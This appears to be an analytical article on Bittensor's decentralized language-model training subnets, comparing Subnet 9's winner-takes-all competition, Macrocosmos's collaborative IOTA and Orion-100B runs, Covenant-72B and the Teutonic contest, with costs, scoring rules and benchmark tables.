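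The miners' pages don't provide the missing information. Featherless' listing for one miner's 14B model, *souging/souging-sn9-14b-001*, has "More Information Needed" in place of training data and benchmark results.

Two other sources offer some support. Kassab and Bloomberg credited Subnet 9 in December 2024 with state-of-the-art perplexity on FineWeb-Edu, but they gave no figure and saw a significant gap on popular benchmarks. Gradients, a Bittensor subnet that fine-tunes models for users, compared a 3B model from Subnet 9 with Meta's Llama 3.2 3B. Its miners fine-tuned both on two instruction datasets, LaMini-Instruction and Google's FLAN, and Gradients reported that the Subnet 9 model won. This comparison is more useful than one with GPT-2 because Llama 3.2 was a recent model of the same size. However, Gradients had an interest in the outcome, and its test measured how well the models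 adapted to those tasks, not how capable they were overall.

In its Bittensor documentation, Macrocosmos also says it demonstrated that adding code, science and mathematics to the web text helped bring the models closer to the state of the art, but it again gives no figures. The claim is plausible, since miners now had a reason to train on those subjects, but showing it would have required benchmark scores for comparable models trained with and without the mixture. Macrocosmos also makes the much broader claim in the documentation that Subnet 9 "has no limits" beyond the volume and quality of public data, which its published results do not come close to supporting.

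### The $5 million paid to miners

According to Macrocosmos and colleagues, the estimated $5 million that miners had earned by August 2024 funded all the results in the whitepaper. That is in the same range as the computing cost of a single, much stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Meta used 1.46 million H100 hours to train it, which would cost about $3.7 million at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour.

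But the $5 million is what miners earned, and they could have spent more or less than that on computing. A leader who was holding back a better model kept earning without training anything, while a team that never reached the top could spend heavily and earn almost nothing. The sum also covers every competition since November 2023, so it can't show the cost of any single model. Macrocosmos and colleagues don't explain how they converted TAO into dollars, which matters because the token's price is volatile.

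The cost to the network was higher than the miners' income, because validators and the subnet's owner also received new TAO. If miners were already getting the 41% share that Maymin describes, their $5 million implies a total of about $12 million.

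## What did outsiders conclude, and what have later designs shown?

Kassab and Bloomberg reviewed Subnet 9 for Crucible Labs in December 2024, as part of a survey of Bittensor's training subnets. Crucible voted on the subnets' funding as a Bittensor validator, so it had a stake in the outcome. It had reason to want Bittensor as a whole to do well, but also to identify subnets that were a poor use of money.

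### Crucible Labs' assessment

Kassab and Bloomberg credited Subnet 9 with state-of-the-art perplexity on FineWeb-Edu, but they saw a benchmark gap for competition subnets as a group. They blamed the gap largely on too little attention to choosing training data and to fine-tuning and other post-training.

The point about data fits Subnet 9 well, since validators had scored every model on a single web dataset until the month before. Post-training probably explains less, because Sumo-T9-7B was 12 points behind Llama 3 8B on average when both were only pretrained. Computing power, which the two analysts leave out, must also have mattered. Few miners could risk anything like Meta's training budget on a prize they might not win.

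The analysts worried about that gamble and questioned whether the reward structure could last as models grew. They also thought success depended heavily on how much machine-learning expertise Bittensor could attract. The winners tended to keep what they learned to themselves.

They also asked whether Bittensor should pay for absolute benchmark scores instead of for beating other miners. On Subnet 9, the leading 14B model earned the same share whether it was close to the best open models or far behind them, as long as no rival miner had a better one. Paying for benchmark scores would have tied rewards to how good the model was, but it would also have encouraged miners to train for the benchmarks, which is why Macrocosmos had avoided them.

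Kassab and Bloomberg thought it was too early to say whether competition or collaborative training would produce the best open models, but they leaned towards collaboration. It could pool more hardware, and miners could expect steadier pay because rewards depended on the computing power they contributed. Kassab and Bloomberg expected competitions to be better at producing research breakthroughs, since miners could try anything, but thought the timing of those breakthroughs would be less predictable.

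This was a prediction about the future, since the two collaborative subnets they examined were training models of only 1 billion and 1.2 billion parameters, while Subnet 9 had a contest for 14-billion-parameter models. Even outside Bittensor, the largest collaborative model they listed had 15 billion parameters.

### Coldint's wider rewards

Coldint, the team behind Subnet 29, tried to fix some of these problems without giving up competition. It registered the subnet in July 2024 and built it from a copy of Subnet 9's code, but spread the rewards more widely. Kassab and Bloomberg counted 16 miners there, compared with six on Subnet 9.

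The difference is consistent with winner-takes-all rewards keeping people away, but it is weak evidence. The two subnets also offered different model sizes and types, and with several places paid, some teams may have run more than one of the 16 miners. The analysts give no scores for Coldint's models, so it is unclear whether the extra miners led to better models.

Coldint's clearer achievement was reducing the hardware needed for validation. Its validators could test a 10.5B model on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, although the weights alone take up 21 of the card's 24 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per parameter. Macrocosmos required an 80-gigabyte data-centre chip for its 14B contest. Coldint also had a 20.1B competition, so the competition format had not reached its limit at 14B, Subnet 9's largest size.

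### Why Macrocosmos switched to IOTA

Macrocosmos had moved towards collaboration by the following spring. Cruz's *Orion-100B* dates the start of work on IOTA to April 2025, while the old competition was still running. The company wanted to train models too large for one miner's hardware and to end model hoarding.

IOTA does the first by dividing a model's layers among miners. Quinque and colleagues describe a central program, the orchestrator, that assigns each miner a part of the model. Miners with the first layers process the text and send the resulting numbers, called activations, to miners with the next layers. The last miners calculate the loss. Corrections then travel back along the chain, and each miner uses them to adjust its own layers. Several miners work on the same part at once and periodically merge their versions.

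To check this work, a validator picks a miner at random, reruns part of its training without the miner knowing, and compares the results. Pay depends on how many backward passes (the correcting half of each training step) the miner has completed. Each score counts for a fixed period and then drops to zero. Miners gain nothing by holding back finished work, because only submitted work earns anything.

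However, miners lose most of their freedom in IOTA, because a validator can reproduce a miner's calculations only if both follow the same procedure. Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that the design does not let miners improve the training algorithm for now. On the old Subnet 9, a miner could win by choosing better data or a better training method. Macrocosmos makes those choices in IOTA, so IOTA lacks the advantage that Kassab and Bloomberg saw in competitions.

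IOTA also has to move far more data. Chips in a data centre can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second, while typical internet connections carry 50 to 200 megabits per second. Quinque and colleagues estimate that activations must be compressed by a factor of 100 to 300 for internet transfers to take about as long as transfers in a data centre. In early experiments, they compressed activations by a factor of up to 128.

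### From a failed launch to Orion-100B

Macrocosmos made its first attempt in early June 2025, when it split a 15B model into five stages and opened the training to anyone. According to Cruz, the system broke down almost immediately because of overload and attacks by participants.

In July the company scaled back to a 1.5B-parameter model split into three parts. It ran more than 700 experiments at that scale between August 2025 and April 2026, processing almost 15 trillion tokens. Cruz says the aim was to make the system reliable rather than to train a useful model, and that the system became about ten times faster. Subnet 9 was therefore a test bed for most of a year after the company dropped the competition, which had at least kept producing models that people could download.

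In 2026, Macrocosmos ran a much larger test, Orion-100B. The company split a 100B model into 16 stages and ran three copies of each, using 48 Nvidia A100 chips in five data centres across the United States. Compression reduced each transfer of activations from 140.6 megabytes to 2.2. Training ran at about 65% of the speed the same chips would have reached in one data centre.

This is good evidence that people can split a very large model across the internet without a severe loss of speed. The run did not produce a usable model. Macrocosmos stopped it after about two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, or 2 trillion tokens for a model of this size. At Orion's average of 9,000 tokens a second, that would take about seven years. Running more copies of each stage would speed up training but cost more.

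Macrocosmos rented all 48 chips itself, so the run did not have to deal with strangers who might cheat or attack the system, the problem that had caused the 2025 launch to fail. Cruz lists open participation as a later step, along with mixed hardware and consumer machines. The company runs an open version on Bittensor, called Train at Home, but he says it needs more work before it can train large models with acceptable speed and quality.

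### Covenant-72B

Subnet 3, another collaborative project, was training a 1.2B-parameter model when Kassab and Bloomberg wrote. It later produced Covenant-72B, which has about five times as many parameters as Subnet 9's largest models. This supported their confidence in collaboration, at least on model size.

Covenant-72B did not remove the memory limit, though. Cruz explains that every participant had to hold the whole model, which took a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips at about $50 an hour. A full set of 16 Nvidia A100 chips for Orion costs about $20 an hour, and a participant can join with a single chip for $1.25 an hour. Taking part in Orion is therefore cheaper, but training may not be cheaper overall, because the eight B200s can do more than three times as much computing as the sixteen A100s by Nvidia's peak figures.

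### The competition returns on Subnet 3

Covenant AI, the company behind that model, left Bittensor in April 2026. Const, who had co-written Subnet 9's whitepaper, then rebuilt Subnet 3 as a competition called Teutonic. According to TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026), Const argued that the collaborative design had forced everyone onto the same hardware and left miners little room to improve anything. Teutonic let miners train however they liked and paid everything to the leader.

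The main contest ran from 2 June to 10 August 2026. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the page describing the resulting model, reports that challengers won 203 of 2,163 duels against the leader. The whole contest was based on rebasing, since miners normally started from the current leader's model.

A duel used a statistical test in place of Subnet 9's percentage threshold. The validator ran both models on the same sequences of 2,048 tokens and calculated, for each sequence i,

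dᵢ = (leader's loss on i) − (challenger's loss on i)

It then drew a random sample from these differences, with repeats allowed, and averaged it, repeating this 10,000 times. This procedure, called bootstrapping, shows how much the average might vary with the choice of text. From the spread of these averages, it took a cautious lower estimate of the challenger's advantage, at a significance level of 0.001. The challenger won only if this estimate was above 0.0015.

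Suppose a challenger's loss is 0.004 lower on average. If the lower estimate of this advantage is 0.001, the leader stays, because too much of the advantage could be luck, but at 0.002 the challenger takes over.

Teutonic's rule is better than Subnet 9's. Subnet 9's epsilon threshold had to guard against both lucky samples and trivial changes to a copied model, and no single percentage was right for both. Teutonic's confidence test guards against lucky samples, so its minimum margin only has to rule out trivial changes. A loss reduction of 0.0015 lowers perplexity by about 0.15%, less than a third of the 0.5% that Subnet 9 originally required. At a significance level of 0.001, chance should account for only about two wins in 2,163 duels.

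If the leader still took all the rewards in the summer round, the new test did not remove the motive for hoarding improvements. The lead changed hands about every eight hours on average, but that does not rule out hoarding. A miner with a big improvement could have released it in small steps, each just large enough to win, which would also produce frequent changes of leader.

### Teutonic-I's scores

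The table compares several of Dendrite Holdings' results with the scores Tensorplex Labs reported in 2024 for Sumo-T9-7B, its Subnet 9 model. INTELLECT-1 is a collaborative model that the company Prime Intellect finished in late 2024.

| Benchmark | Sumo-T9-7B | INTELLECT-1 10B | Covenant-72B | Quasar-10B | Teutonic-I 10B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 47.5 | 44.80 | 56.83 | 41.89 | 63.82 |
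| HellaSwag | 76.7 | 70.26 | 80.61 | 62.37 | 79.42 |
| MMLU | 44.3 | 32.69 | 67.11 | 49.63 | 75.29 |
| TruthfulQA | 37.2 | 35.45 | 49.41 | 41.01 | 49.58 |
| Winogrande | 70.2 | 63.30 | 75.85 | 56.27 | 77.35 |

Teutonic-I, which has 8.6 billion parameters, beat Covenant-72B on ten of the eleven benchmarks that Dendrite Holdings used, losing only on HellaSwag.

Sumo came out months before INTELLECT-1 and had fewer parameters, yet scored higher on all five benchmarks here. The two companies may have used different test settings, and Sumo may not have been trained from scratch, but this is some evidence that Subnet 9's miners produced better models than early collaborative training did.

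### What the Teutonic miners started with

How much credit the competition deserves for Teutonic-I depends on which model the miners started from, and Dendrite Holdings does not name it. The most likely candidate is Quasar-10B, because Teutonic-I has the Quasar architecture and Dendrite Holdings includes Quasar-10B among its comparison models.

SILX AI's *Quasar-10B* describes this model as a conversion of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, a pretrained model from the Chinese company Alibaba. SILX AI kept Qwen's weights, replaced some of its attention layers (the parts that relate each token to earlier ones) and trained the result on 30 billion more tokens.

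Two other pages suggest the same ancestry. Hippius' *ranupthestairs/teutonic-5gb7e4b4-v4* (2026), a file listing for what appears to be a contest entry from June, shows a model with the same dimensions as Teutonic-I and code files named after Qwen3.5. CortexLM's *Teutonic-1-Chat-Preview* describes a chat model released under the Teutonic name as part of the Qwen3.5 line and includes a request that users respect the Qwen licence terms. Neither page proves which weights the contest started from, because a new model can use an older model's architecture without its learned weights. Still, the starting weights are much more likely to have been derived from Qwen than to have been random.

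If Quasar-10B was the starting point, the miners raised its MMLU score by almost 26 points in ten weeks. Some of that large gain may have been recovery, because replacing layers in a trained model usually damages it, and further training can restore abilities the original already had. A comparison with Qwen3.5-9B-Base would settle this, but Dendrite Holdings does not include one.

Even less is clear about the training data, which each miner chose and Dendrite Holdings does not identify. The validators drew test passages from 12 datasets totaling more than 4 trillion tokens, and changed the mixture as the models improved. Dendrite Holdings does not name these datasets or say whether anyone checked them for benchmark questions. If the miners trained on text containing benchmark questions, some of the gain would come from having seen the answers. Miners may also have trained on the outputs of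 stronger models, since the rules let them choose their own methods.

### What Teutonic-I implies about Subnet 9

Teutonic-I weakens the case against competition. Separate miners, each building on the last winning model, greatly improved a model in ten weeks, and it beat a far larger model trained collaboratively. Subnet 9 used the same basic idea, so its modest results may have been due more to its data, scoring rules and the money available than to competition itself.

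Teutonic-I can't show that Subnet 9's own models were better than their published scores suggest. It is also weak evidence about pretraining from scratch if Alibaba had already done most of the training. Covenant's participants trained all 72 billion parameters themselves, so the two benchmark scores don't fairly compare the two methods.

Teutonic's next model could provide a better test. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a starting checkpoint with random weights, so any ability the model gains will have to come from the miners' training. The weights take up about 220 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and training needs several times that much memory. Competitors will therefore need a server full of data-centre chips, a barrier Macrocosmos gave up the format to avoid.
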